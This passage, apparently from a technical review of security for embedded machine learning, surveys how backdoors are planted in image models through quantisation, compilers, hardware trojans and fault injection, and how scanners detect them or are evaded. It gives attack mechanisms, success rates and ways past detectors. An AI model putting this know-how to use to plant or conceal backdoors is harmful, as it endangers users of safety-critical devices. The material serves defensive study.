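Suppose one unit in a network takes four pixels from the corner of a picture, each worth 1 if bright and 0 if dark. It multiplies each by 0.06, adds the results, subtracts 0.3 and passes the total on only if it is positive. With all four pixels bright, the total is 0.24 − 0.3 = −0.06, so the unit outputs zero. A converter rounds the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.1, so each 0.06 becomes 0.1 and the same four pixels give 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If later layers turn a positive output from this unit into a higher score for "speed limit 80", the bright corner is a trigger in the converted model, though it has no effect in the original.

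Researchers had built backdoors of this kind by 2021. The attacker trains the model so that the backdoor works only after rounding, so a scan of the floating-point model finds no working backdoor. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) reports that one such attack had an average success rate of 99.7% after conversion, with no average loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

The attacker has to predict how the buyer will round the weights, though. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that a small change in the conversion method can weaken or remove the backdoor, and that an existing defence works by changing the rounding. In their test of an attack of this older kind with 4-bit weights, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 93.7% to 86.8%.

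Their own attack, QURA, tampers with the converter and leaves the training unchanged. With a step size of 0.01, an unmodified converter stores a weight of 0.237 as 24. A tampered one could store 23, which raises the error from 0.003 to 0.007. Nobody would notice that in one weight, but a network has thousands or millions of weights, and the attacker can choose whether to round each one up or down. QURA rounds some weights to strengthen the response to a trigger and others to keep ordinary answers correct. It needs no training data, only the sample images that users normally give a converter to set its step sizes. The CIFAR-10 tests used 512 of these images, about as many as the 500 that Celen used for the traffic-sign model.

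| Model, on CIFAR-10 | Attack success, 4-bit | Clean accuracy, honest and tampered | Attack success, 8-bit | Clean accuracy, honest and tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 87.8% | 91.6%, 91.4% | 35.1% | 92.1%, 88.9% |
| VGG-16 (an older convolutional network) | 99.9% | 90.3%, 89.7% | 61.3% | 91.1%, 90.5% |
| Vision Transformer | 99.99% | 96.4%, 97.3% | 99.2% | 97.5%, 97.2% |

The attack is weaker with 8 bits than with 4 because the steps are 17 times finer over the same range, so rounding a weight in the wrong direction changes it much less. Forcing the attack to work at 8 bits can ruin the model. On a set of photographs in 200 classes, the 8-bit ResNet18 gave the attacker's answer 95% of the time, but its clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 20.5%, which an acceptance test would catch. The traffic-sign camera has 8-bit weights and only 19,419 parameters, so an attacker would have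 far fewer roundings to choose from than in any of these networks. The danger is greater for designers who use 4-bit weights to fit a model into a very small chip.

The attacker also can't use just any trigger, because the tampered tool calculates a patch to suit the particular model. In the ResNet18 test, an ordinary patch of the same size worked only 3% of the time. The attacker therefore has to find out the pattern afterwards, for example by obtaining the converted model.

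Retraining from the agreed seed wouldn't reveal QURA, because the floating-point model is genuine, but a scanner might. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct triggers, flagged seven of nine models with the basic attack, but none after the researchers adapted the trigger to evade it. Chen and colleagues also suggest comparing the weights before and after conversion. Rounding to the nearest step never moves a weight by more than half a step, unless the weight is outside the permitted range, so 0.237 stored as 23 would stand out. Some legitimate converters don't round every weight to the nearest step, because rounding a few the other way preserves accuracy. To check the output of such a converter, the engineer would have to repeat the conversion with a trusted copy of the tool and compare the integers.

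### A tampered compiler

In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can add a backdoor to a program whose source code is clean. In ImpNet, Clifford and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They modified TVM, a widely used model compiler, so that it adds a small trigger detector next to the network without changing the weights. When the detector finds its pattern in the input, the program outputs the attacker's answer instead of the network's.

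The result is closer to malicious code in firmware than to a learned backdoor. It works as precisely as ordinary code, with an attack success rate of 100% and no change in clean accuracy. The trigger for pictures is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which each of the 300 colour values either equals a reference value or differs from it by one level. That allows about 10⁹⁰ patterns, too many for anyone to find the right one by chance or by searching. For text, the trigger is the spacing between repetitions of the word "and". It doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, but it would be much easier to find by searching because there are only roughly 4.8 million possible patterns.

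An attacker could distribute a compiled model, offer a ready-built compiler that users install without seeing its source, or contribute code to a legitimate compiler project. The last route suits attacks on embedded devices, because compilers need new code for each new type of chip. A project team that checks only whether the contributed code compiles models correctly would accept it.

The researchers examined a compiled language model containing a backdoor with Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. The names of three added functions hinted at the backdoor, but an attacker who ships the compiled model can remove names. The researchers think someone who already knows the attack could detect it, but that detection is infeasible in general. A sign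 recogniser compiles to a much smaller program, so a backdoor in one should be easier to find.

The picture trigger is also fragile. Its pattern consists of differences of a single brightness level, which would be scrambled by the traffic-sign camera's sensor noise or by shrinking the image to 32 by 32 grey pixels. Clifford and colleagues accept that random noise or JPEG compression could disable this version, and suggest adding error correction to make it sturdier. As demonstrated, the attack would work for someone who can feed a digital image into the wires between the sensor and the chip, but not for someone who can only put a sticker on a sign. A defender can exploit this fragility by running the model twice on each image, once with faint noise added, and comparing the answers. For the traffic-sign camera, that would double the time per image to 110 milliseconds.

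Attackers have compromised tools that machine learning engineers use. Clifford and colleagues cite a malicious component that got into PyTorch, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues mention an attack on Python developers that affected more than 170,000 users. They also cite an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who allegedly put malicious code into the company's AI training system in 2024. These incidents make a tampered converter or compiler plausible, though none of the three reports describes a backdoor planted in a model.

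A trigger detector can also be built into the network's design, the list of layers and connections that a supplier delivers with the weights. This is called an architectural backdoor. Retraining changes only the weights, so the detector remains even when the buyer trains from fresh random weights with clean data and a jointly chosen seed. In a 2022 example by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, the trigger caused a wrong answer 89.1% of the time, though the attacker couldn't choose which one, and the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by 1.5%. A small model may have only a dozen or so layers, so engineers can defend against this by reading the design and questioning any connection that has no obvious purpose.

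### An honest compiler

In the compiler study by Chen and colleagues (not the team behind QURA), the attacker supplies only a model and does not tamper with the tools. The buyer then compiles the model with an official compiler.

Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, which is why training on different graphics processors gives different weights. Compilers change that order on purpose to save time. The study gives the example of a small network that calculates

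(0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0

which the compiler merges into 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal in algebra, but a computer stores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 only approximately, so the results can differ in their last digits. With three compilers on two kinds of processor, the largest differences in the models' outputs ranged from about 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻¹². On 100 randomly chosen test pictures, every model gave the same labels before and after compilation.

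An attacker can turn such a difference into a backdoor by putting a threshold between the two values. Suppose that, on a picture with the trigger, one unit computes 1.0000001 in the original model and 1.0000004 after compilation. If the unit outputs only the amount above 1.0000002, it outputs zero before compilation and a tiny positive number afterward. Later layers can amplify that number until it determines the model's answer. On pictures without the trigger, the value stays below the threshold in both versions.

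Across six image models, the trigger worked no more often than chance before compilation (10.7% of the time on a dataset with ten classes, for example) and between 96.6% and 100% of the time afterward. On clean images, the compiled and uncompiled models gave the same label at least 99.9% of the time. Four detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models, because the trigger didn't work yet. The study doesn't report the same scans on the compiled models. Those scans would have been a more demanding test of the attack, but also harder to run, since compiled programs normally leave out the functions that many scanners need to search for a trigger.

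The attacker needs to know roughly which compiler the buyer will use, although some of the backdoors also worked after compilation with a different tool, and one worked with all of them. The researchers also aimed a backdoor at a single combination of compiler and processor, where it succeeded 99.8% of the time while staying at chance level on the other five. A buyer who tests with one compiler and ships with another would miss such a backdoor. Further training reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 5% and 24% on three models, which was still above chance.

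These results don't transfer easily to the traffic-sign camera. The study used floating-point numbers on server processors and graphics cards, whereas the camera adds integers. Unless the total exceeds the available range, integers add up to the same total in any order, so reordering creates no gap for the attack to use. The conversion to 8 bits would also change weights by thousandths, which is thousands of times more than the gap the attack depends on, and would probably stop the attack from working. A larger board that runs floating-point models is more exposed.

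Chen and colleagues then looked for natural triggers in the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, one of which had over 220 million downloads. They compiled the models without changing them and found triggers in 31. This number is less alarming given their method, because they first adjusted a picture until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so a difference in the sixth decimal place could change which was higher. When compilation changed the label, they kept replacing the less important pixels with random values as long as the remaining pixels still caused the label to change 80% of the time.

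The triggers were still large. One could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of the picture if that model takes the usual 224 by 224 pixels. The other half contained random noise, so the 80% doesn't describe how the trigger would work on real photographs. The change may also only swap two answers that the model already scored almost equally. Tao and colleagues' natural triggers were far more dangerous, since some of their small patches worked on most ordinary photographs. The 31 cases show that agreement on 100 test pictures doesn't prove that a compiled model is equivalent to the original, but they don't show that somebody could use these models' flaws against a camera on the road.

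### A chip that replaces the weights

Larger embedded systems often have an accelerator, a circuit that does a neural network's multiplications faster than a general processor. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a hardware trojan to a commercial accelerator designed by the chip company Xilinx. The trojan replaces a few of a traffic-sign model's weights as they enter the accelerator. The stored model never changes, so its hash still matches and a scan of the file finds no backdoor.

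The chip's designers usually don't know which model it will run, so the attack has two stages. Someone first adds an inactive trojan during design or manufacture. Once the device is in use, an attacker obtains a copy of its model, works out which weights to replace, and loads the replacements into the trojan, perhaps while a car containing the device is in a workshop. Splitting the attack this way also lets the attacker sell thousands of identical chips and activate the trojan in only a few.

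The trojan has little room to store replacement weights, so Warnecke and colleagues looked for backdoors that change as few weights as possible. They found that smaller triggers need more changes. With a trigger covering 6.25% of the picture, changing 7 weights was enough for a 90% success rate, but a trigger covering 1% required 617 changes. Another method needed even fewer changes but made them so large that they stretched the range of the weights, so the converter altered nearly every number in the last layer when it quantised the model.

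In the finished demonstration, the trojan replaced 30 weights, and the model classified stop signs with the trigger as "right of way". The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and added no processing time. The paper describes the 30 weights as 0.069% of the parameters, which fits the number in the network's last layer. The whole network has millions of weights, so the 30 are a much smaller share of the total.

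Manufacturers sometimes look for trojans by comparing a chip with one known to be clean, but no clean chip exists if the designer or a supplier of circuit blocks added the trojan. An ordinary model update may help more, because the trojan identifies its target model by the exact weights and would stay inactive after retraining until the attacker reprogrammed it. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that a later version of the trojan could accept approximate matches, since their backdoors still worked 79% to 92% of the time after further training.

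The attacker needs access to the chip's production and later to the device. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and multinational corporations, especially when the targets are military or aerospace systems. The attack would be expensive to use against a single traffic-sign camera, and the Pico has no accelerator in which to place this trojan.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts the weights so that up to three neurons give unusually high values when the trigger is present. The model still classifies the picture correctly, because nothing in its later layers responds to those values. A trojan in the chip monitors the neurons and changes the final scores when the values are high enough. The trojan needs very little circuitry because it only checks the eight exponent bits, which store a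 floating-point number's rough size, or in another version a single bit.

On handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 100% with a negligible loss of clean accuracy. The extra circuitry increased area and power use by as little as 0.01%. Model scanners missed the backdoor, as expected, since the model gives the wrong answer only when it runs on the altered hardware. Testing the complete device could reveal the backdoor, but only if the testers happened to use the trigger. The trojan could also stay inactive until a second condition was met, such as several months of operation, so even the right trigger would have no effect during factory tests.

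Amgain and colleagues call the hardware trojan undetectable, but they didn't test any method for finding hardware trojans. They argue, reasonably, that the chip has too many possible states to test and that the trojan's circuit is too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing differences. The attack requires a malicious chip maker who receives the customer's model. Either the customer has unknowingly downloaded a model that already contains the altered weights, or the chip maker alters a clean model before installing it. As evidence that such an attacker could exist, they cite backdoors found in the silicon of military-grade chips, but they acknowledge that such incidents haven't been widely observed in neural network accelerators.

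### Weights that change in memory

An attacker can alter the weights after the device has loaded them, without changing the stored file or the chip's design. Changing a single bit can alter a weight drastically. The 8-bit weight 24, which stands for 0.24 in the earlier example, has the bits 00011000. Flipping the first bit turns it into −104, or −1.04. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.24 into about 8 × 10³⁷.

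The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attacks that use such flips to plant a backdoor. Most of them target quantised models and need up to about a hundred flips. Two attacks published in 2025, OneFlip and SoleFlip, need just one. OneFlip was also the first to do this to a full-precision model.

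The older attacks could be easy to notice. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran one called TBT for comparison with QURA, changing 150 weights cut clean accuracy from 93% to 13%. With 512 changes, the backdoor worked 93% of the time and accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, but making that many changes means flipping many bits in exactly the right places. Warnecke and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single flip could take days. An attack that needs only one flip avoids much of this difficulty, but the attacker still has to run a program on the device and flip one particular bit.

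Rowhammer works on DRAM, the main memory of computers and larger boards. The Pico keeps its weights in flash and has a different kind of working memory, so Rowhammer doesn't apply to it. Researchers have used a laser to change weights as a similar microcontroller loaded them from flash, but that requires opening the chip's package and using specialised laboratory instruments. A 2026 comparison that Hommes and colleagues cite found 8-bit integers more resistant to a single electromagnetic fault than floating-point numbers, which fits the difference between −1.04 and 8 × 10³⁷.

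A hash check at the factory cannot detect later changes to the weights in memory, so a defence has to check them again while the device is in use.

### A fault as the trigger

In LATCH, an attack that Hommes and colleagues published in July 2026, a fault in the chip instead activates a backdoor that the attacker has already planted in the model. The scene in front of the camera contains no trigger.

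Each layer of an image network passes grids of numbers, called feature maps, to the next layer. A short electromagnetic pulse near the chip, or a brief dip in its supply voltage, can corrupt one of these numbers during computation. Hommes and colleagues first measured which corrupted value a particular fault produces, and found cases where one byte reliably became 127, the highest value a signed 8-bit number can have. They then planted a backdoor that responds to that value in that position, either by poisoning the training or by editing the weights of a finished model. Without the backdoor, the same fault had no effect on the model's answers.

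They tested the attack on ARM Cortex-M4 microcontrollers, which are common in small devices, using 8-bit models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In the table, the first two columns of figures give the share of attempts that produced the intended fault, and the last gives the attack success rate once the fault had occurred.

| Pictures and place of the fault | Intended fault, electromagnetic pulse | Intended fault, voltage dip | Attack success after the fault |
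|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one input pixel | 34.3% | 32.2% | 100% |
| Digits, first layer | 20.2% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Digits, second layer | 17.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits, second layer, a single instruction | 13.0% | not tested | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, second layer | 5.8% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% in the last column doesn't mean that every pulse works. If each pulse has a chance p of causing the right fault, the chance that at least one of n pulses does so is

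1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 13%, at least one of ten pulses should succeed about 75% of the time, and in the experiment 76% of the first successes came within ten attempts. At 5.8%, an attacker would need 17 attempts on average. The voltage method did much better inside the network, but it was tested on a different board whose processor ran at less than a quarter of the speed, so the two columns aren't a fair comparison of the methods.

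Hommes and colleagues tried four detectors on the backdoored models.

| Where the backdoor responds | Neural Cleanse | STRIP | Activation Clustering | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, input pixel | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Digits, first layer | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Digits, second layer | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| CIFAR-10, input pixel | caught | caught | caught | missed |
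| CIFAR-10, first layer | caught | missed | missed | missed |
| CIFAR-10, second layer | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Fewer detectors caught the backdoor as the fault moved deeper into the network. Most of these methods look for a trigger in the input, and there may be no picture that produces the same value as a fault in the second layer. STRIP normally mixes pictures together and checks how the model's outputs change. The researchers adapted it to inject the fault during the test. This version detected the backdoor almost perfectly, but it also rejected nearly every harmless input. The researchers think a better balance is possible and leave it to future work. Even with the adapted version, a defender who doesn't know which fault the attacker uses would have many positions and values to try.

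Another defence tries to detect the fault itself. The chip carries out an operation twice, mixing in and then removing a different random number each time, and compares the results. To copy a pixel value x, for example, it calculates (x + r) − r with two different values of r. A fault in one calculation makes the results disagree. In a test with 500 electromagnetic pulses, 21.4% triggered an alarm and none caused an undetected fault.

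An attacker who can cause two matching faults would get past the comparison. The two pulses would have to come within 400 nanoseconds of each other. The researchers' equipment was too slow, needing 800 nanoseconds to recover, but they note that a commercially available device can send pulses 10 nanoseconds apart. The protection also uses ten instructions in place of each multiply-and-add instruction, which accounts for most of the network's computation. If the traffic-sign camera spent nearly all its time on such instructions, an image would take about half a second instead of 55 milliseconds. Protecting only the copying of the input slows the device far less, but leaves the feature maps exposed.

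Hommes and colleagues describe both fault methods as inexpensive, but their electromagnetic setup included a commercial probe on a precision positioning stage, a few millimetres or less from the chip's surface. They had also added code to the device to signal when the target operation began. They expect the attack to be harder without that signal but still possible. An attacker would also need an identical chip to practise on and a way to get the backdoored model into the product. To attack a moving car, they would have to fit all this equipment inside the camera's housing, and each successful pulse would change the answer for just one image. The attack is more practical against a device the attacker can keep on a bench and try repeatedly, such as a stolen lock that recognises its owner's face.

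## Testing a finished model for backdoors before it ships

Engineers testing a finished model for backdoors have to look for a trigger they have never seen. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's outputs to reconstruct one. Weight analysis needs no images and instead checks the weights for statistical oddities, usually by comparing the model with others known to be clean or backdoored.

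### Searching for the trigger

Making a sound traffic-sign model read every sign as "speed limit 80" takes a large patch, because the patch has to hide whatever sign was there before. If the model has a backdoor, a small yellow square may be enough. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built a scanner on this difference. For each class in turn, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put every picture in that class. It then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others. The altered picture is

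x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

In the terms of *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), m is a mask that controls the size of the trigger, and Δ is the trigger's value at each pixel. Where m is 0 the picture stays as it was, and where m is 1 the patch replaces it. The scanner adjusts m and Δ together to minimise

Σ L(f(x′), y_t) + λ·‖m‖₁

y_t is the class under test, L measures how far the model's output is from that class, and the sum is over a set of ordinary pictures. ‖m‖₁ adds up all the values in the mask to measure the size of the patch, and λ sets how much weight that size gets.

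Suppose a model has seven classes and the patches come out at 16, 55, 60, 64, 66, 72 and 80 pixels. The median is 64. The sizes differ from it by 48, 9, 4, 0, 2, 8 and 16, and the median of those differences is 8. Multiplying 8 by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index of the smallest patch is then

|16 − 64| / (1.4826 × 8) ≈ 4.0

The scanner treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, so it would report this class as the attacker's target. If the attacker had used a bigger trigger and the smallest patch had been 45 pixels, the index would be only 1.6 and the model would pass. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives the example of a trigger that looks like a natural reflection. This trigger hardly changes how the picture looks, but it covers so many pixels that the scanner can reconstruct it correctly and still not flag it.

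The threshold also causes false alarms. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but this misreads the statistic. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values fall more than two standard deviations below the middle. If patch sizes were independent and followed a bell curve, a clean model with 10 classes would have at least one patch that small 21% of the time, and a clean model with 43 classes would have one 63% of the time. Real patch sizes don't fit these assumptions exactly, but *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the threshold sometimes produces very high false-positive rates.

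The search can also be unreliable. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) found that Neural Cleanse was unstable and that its settings needed careful tuning for each data set, model and even trigger shape. In nearly all of the paper's tests, the reconstructed trigger didn't resemble the real one.

Searching every class is also slow. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, report that it takes more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, describe several faster successors. K-Arm concentrates on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest, which cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older scanners. ODSCAN handles models that locate several objects in a scene. Older scanners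 took about 50 hours for each such model and TrojAI allowed 10 minutes, but ODSCAN finishes in a few hundred seconds. It considers only polygon-shaped patches, on the grounds that an attacker can stick a patch on a real object but can't easily alter a whole scene.

Other tools look for triggers that aren't patches. UNICORN searches for a transformation of the picture along with a mask and a pattern, and the triggers it reconstructed from eight kinds of attack worked 95.6% of the time on average. All these searches follow the slope of the model's error towards the trigger. An attack called GRASP reshapes that slope so that following it no longer leads to the trigger.

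### Looking at neurons and training data

ABS, another scanner, feeds ordinary pictures to the network, forces one neuron at a time to unusual values and checks how the output changes. If raising a single neuron's value pushes pictures of all kinds into the same class, ABS searches for an input pattern that activates that neuron. Gu and colleagues found the trigger neurons in their sign models by comparing pictures with and without the trigger, whereas ABS tries to find such neurons without having the trigger. The amount of computation grows with the number of neurons, so ABS is slow on large models, but this is less of a problem on small ones.

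Activation clustering, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), uses the model to look for poisoned pictures in its training data. It therefore requires the poisoned training set. The engineer runs every training picture labelled "80" through the model, records the neurons' values and uses a standard algorithm to sort the pictures into two groups. Real "80" signs tend to land in one group and stop signs with yellow squares in the other, because the model reaches the same answer from different features. The next step, according to the University of Idaho's *Lecture 10 Defenses against Poisoning Attacks* (2023), is to remove or relabel the suspect pictures and retrain the model.

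### Reading the weights

One TrojAI team computed statistics for each layer of a model, such as the smallest, largest and average weight and some measures of the layer's structure. It then trained an ordinary classifier on these statistics from models already labelled clean or backdoored. The trained classifier can check a new model quickly, but it gives only a probability that the model is backdoored, whereas trigger inversion, when it succeeds, gives the engineer a pattern to test on new photographs.

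Comparing two networks weight by weight is difficult because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the positions of many weights but not the model's answers. The weights of two models trained from different random starting weights therefore don't correspond by position. Another team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each block by size before comparing them. The table shows how sorting changed the detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

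| Models | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Transformer, German traffic signs | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, street scenes | pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MobileNet, street scenes | pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Sorting helped when the models started from random weights but hurt when they started from pre-trained ones, probably because those models were already aligned with each other and sorting discarded the position information.

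### TrojAI's blind tests

Many researchers test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves, but TrojAI kept its test models secret. Teams packaged their detectors as self-contained programs and sent them to NIST, which ran them on machines without network access and returned only scores and logs. A team could submit about twice a day, so it could in theory have tuned its detector to the hidden models by trial and error. NIST held back another set of models to check for this.

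TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 2.3, and one that gives it 99.99% gets 9.2. Teams responded by avoiding extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. TrojAI later switched to AUC, which compares detectors more fairly but doesn't establish the score at which a manufacturer should stop a shipment.

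The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each family of methods in eight rounds. Different teams produced the scores, so small gaps between the columns mean little.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | not reported | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | not reported | 0.93 |
| Object detection, summer 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
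| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | not reported |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two object-detection rounds show how much weight analysis depends on good reference models. In 2022 all the models came from one data set and two designs, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. In 2023 the data sets and designs varied more, and weight analysis did much worse than trigger inversion. One weight-based method's score dropped from 0.96 to 0.52, about the same as guessing.

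Many detectors had also memorised the models they were trained on. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions by one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the published models but better on the hidden ones. Scores on the main hidden set weren't much better than scores on a separate set that NIST held back, so the teams don't seem to have tuned their detectors to the main set.

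Detectors often failed on models from other rounds as well, even when the task was the same. One team's detector did well in the third round but poorly on models from the second and fourth, though all three rounds involved image classification. Some teams' later detectors worked better on models from earlier rounds. Moving from images to language or another field took substantial new work each time. TrojAI didn't cover audio or speech, so its results offer little evidence about devices that detect spoken commands.

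Reese and colleagues report that detectors worked fairly well when the model's design and source data changed, but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) and the number of passes through the data. A buyer often doesn't know these settings. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the gain didn't always carry over to the held-back models.

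Weaker backdoors also matter, because a trigger that works a third of the time could still cause accidents across a fleet of cars. TrojAI tested detectors on weak backdoors only in language models. In a question-answering round, most detectors' AUC fell by less than 0.05 on backdoors with low attack success rates. In a round with larger models, only 12 of which had weak backdoors, detectors that had been perfect on strong backdoors did much worse on weak ones, and the worst did little better than guessing.

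### Small models without reference sets

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models when reference sets are available. Embedded models are small, which should help. If a network has few spare weights, each of them must change more to hold a backdoor, and larger changes are easier to see. Weight analysis scored 0.99 on the PDF malware models, which had only two to seven layers and took 135 numbers as input. Both families of detection methods did badly on the network-traffic models, which were large image networks reading just 784 bytes at a time. That fits the explanation, though the rounds also differed in other ways.

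Reference sets are harder to obtain. The traffic-sign round supplied 288 labelled models, half of them backdoored, and nobody sells such a collection for the Pico camera. A manufacturer could train its own, though, and the model's small size also helps here. If each one takes two minutes to train, 200 take less than seven hours. In one experiment on small networks that classify clothing, a detector trained on the sorted weights of only 20 models reached an AUC above 0.95. The detector scored up to 0.99 even when the test models had a different trigger from the training models.

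This is encouraging, but the same people trained the reference models and the models under test, using the same data and the same two designs. A buyer without the supplier's photographs or training settings would be comparing the model with reference models that were trained differently. The buyer's classifier might then detect an unusual learning rate instead of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues also warn that quantisation and pruning (removing unimportant weights) can change the weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor. The manufacturer should at least put its reference models through the same converter as the product.

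In one TrojAI method, the tester trains several "student" models to copy the suspect model's answers, then uses them as references by comparing the size of their weights with the original's. If the pictures used for copying contain no trigger, the students are unlikely to learn the backdoor, so a backdoored original tends to differ from its students. Reese and colleagues call this one of the most successful approaches when little data is available. For a small sign recogniser, it would take little computing, and the tester would need only ordinary road-sign photographs, not the supplier's training set.

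### Scanners that read only the last layer

Another approach compares the classes within a single model. The last layer computes a score for each class i:

z_i = w_i · f(x) + b_i

Here f(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the picture, w_i is the class's list of weights and b_i is its offset. If the backdoor's target is "80", that class has to get the highest score for ordinary "80" signs and also for any other sign with a yellow square. When the features can't be negative, as is common, training can easily achieve this by giving the class unusually large positive weights.

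One TrojAI team adds up the weights of each class and applies Dixon's Q-test to the sums. The test divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range. If six classes have sums of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.8, then Q is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. The usual cut-off for six values is about 0.63, so the last class would count as an outlier. The sums also vary in clean models, by an amount that depends on the model's design and data, so the team uses reference models to set a better cut-off.

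Yu and colleagues found this single measure unreliable. In some of the backdoored models they examined, the target class had larger weights. In others it had a larger offset, or its weights had a normal average but an unusual spread. Their scanner, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures and compares the result with a stored profile of clean models.

On a benchmark with more than 5,000 backdoored models, one scanner caught 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones. The best competing scanner that works without data caught under 65%, and the best that uses data caught under 46%. The benchmark covers 12 network designs, from shallow networks to transformers, and 20 kinds of trigger. The first scanner takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, while BARBIE, another recent scanner, takes over five hours for a model with 200 classes.

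If one supplied model in a hundred had a backdoor, 10,000 scans would produce about 97 correct alarms and 94 false ones. About half the alarms would be correct, which is much better than one in nine for the hypothetical detector considered earlier. Slower tests could then separate the backdoored models from the clean ones among the 191 flagged. On a model as small as the Pico's, the scan would take almost no computing time.

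The method needs no photographs, but it does need a stored profile, and one built from large floating-point networks might not apply to a tiny 8-bit model. An attacker who knows the method could also leave the last layer looking normal and put the backdoor in earlier layers.

### A backdoor that black-box tests can't find

All these methods require the weights, or at least the values computed inside the network, but some buyers can only feed inputs to the device and read its outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can stay hidden from any test that uses only inputs and outputs if the tester has limited computing power.

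Their construction uses digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update comes from its manufacturer. The signer can sign any message with a secret key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with only the public key can check a signature but can't produce a valid one for a new message.

A 32-by-32 grey picture shows how this becomes a backdoor. Each of its 1,024 pixels is an 8-bit number. Let the last bit of 512 of those pixels be the place for a signature σ, and let everything else in the picture be the message M. The attacker takes a finished model h and adds a circuit that checks the signature with the public key:

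h̃(M, σ) = the attacker's answer, if σ is a valid signature of M

h̃(M, σ) = h(M, σ), otherwise

In an ordinary photograph, the 512 bits are practically never a valid signature, so h̃ gives the same answers as h. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs M and writes the signature into the picture, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 256.

The two models differ only on pictures with a valid signature, so anyone without the secret key who finds a picture on which they differ has forged a signature. If forging is infeasible, so is finding such a picture. This proof works for any original model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption.

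Reading the circuit doesn't help anyone find a trigger either. A reader could copy a fixed password out of the weights, but this backdoor uses a public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The signature also depends on the rest of the picture, so there is no single patch for a scanner such as Neural Cleanse to reconstruct. Someone who records a triggered picture can replay it but can't make a new one. With the cosine backdoor, by contrast, anyone who has one picture with and without the trigger can work out the secret.

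The theorem doesn't rule out detection by white-box inspection. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the circuit from someone who reads the model, and an inspector could notice a signature checker inside a sign recogniser without being able to forge a signature. They show that a four-layer network can do the checking for some lattice-based signature schemes, so the circuit might blend into a large network, but it would be hard to hide in the Pico's model, which has only 19,419 parameters. The check involves multiplying by a large table of numbers, and even a table with 100 rows and 1,000 columns has 100,000 entries. TrojAI similarly left backdoors in a network's design out of its tests because a buyer can compare the design with a published one fairly easily.

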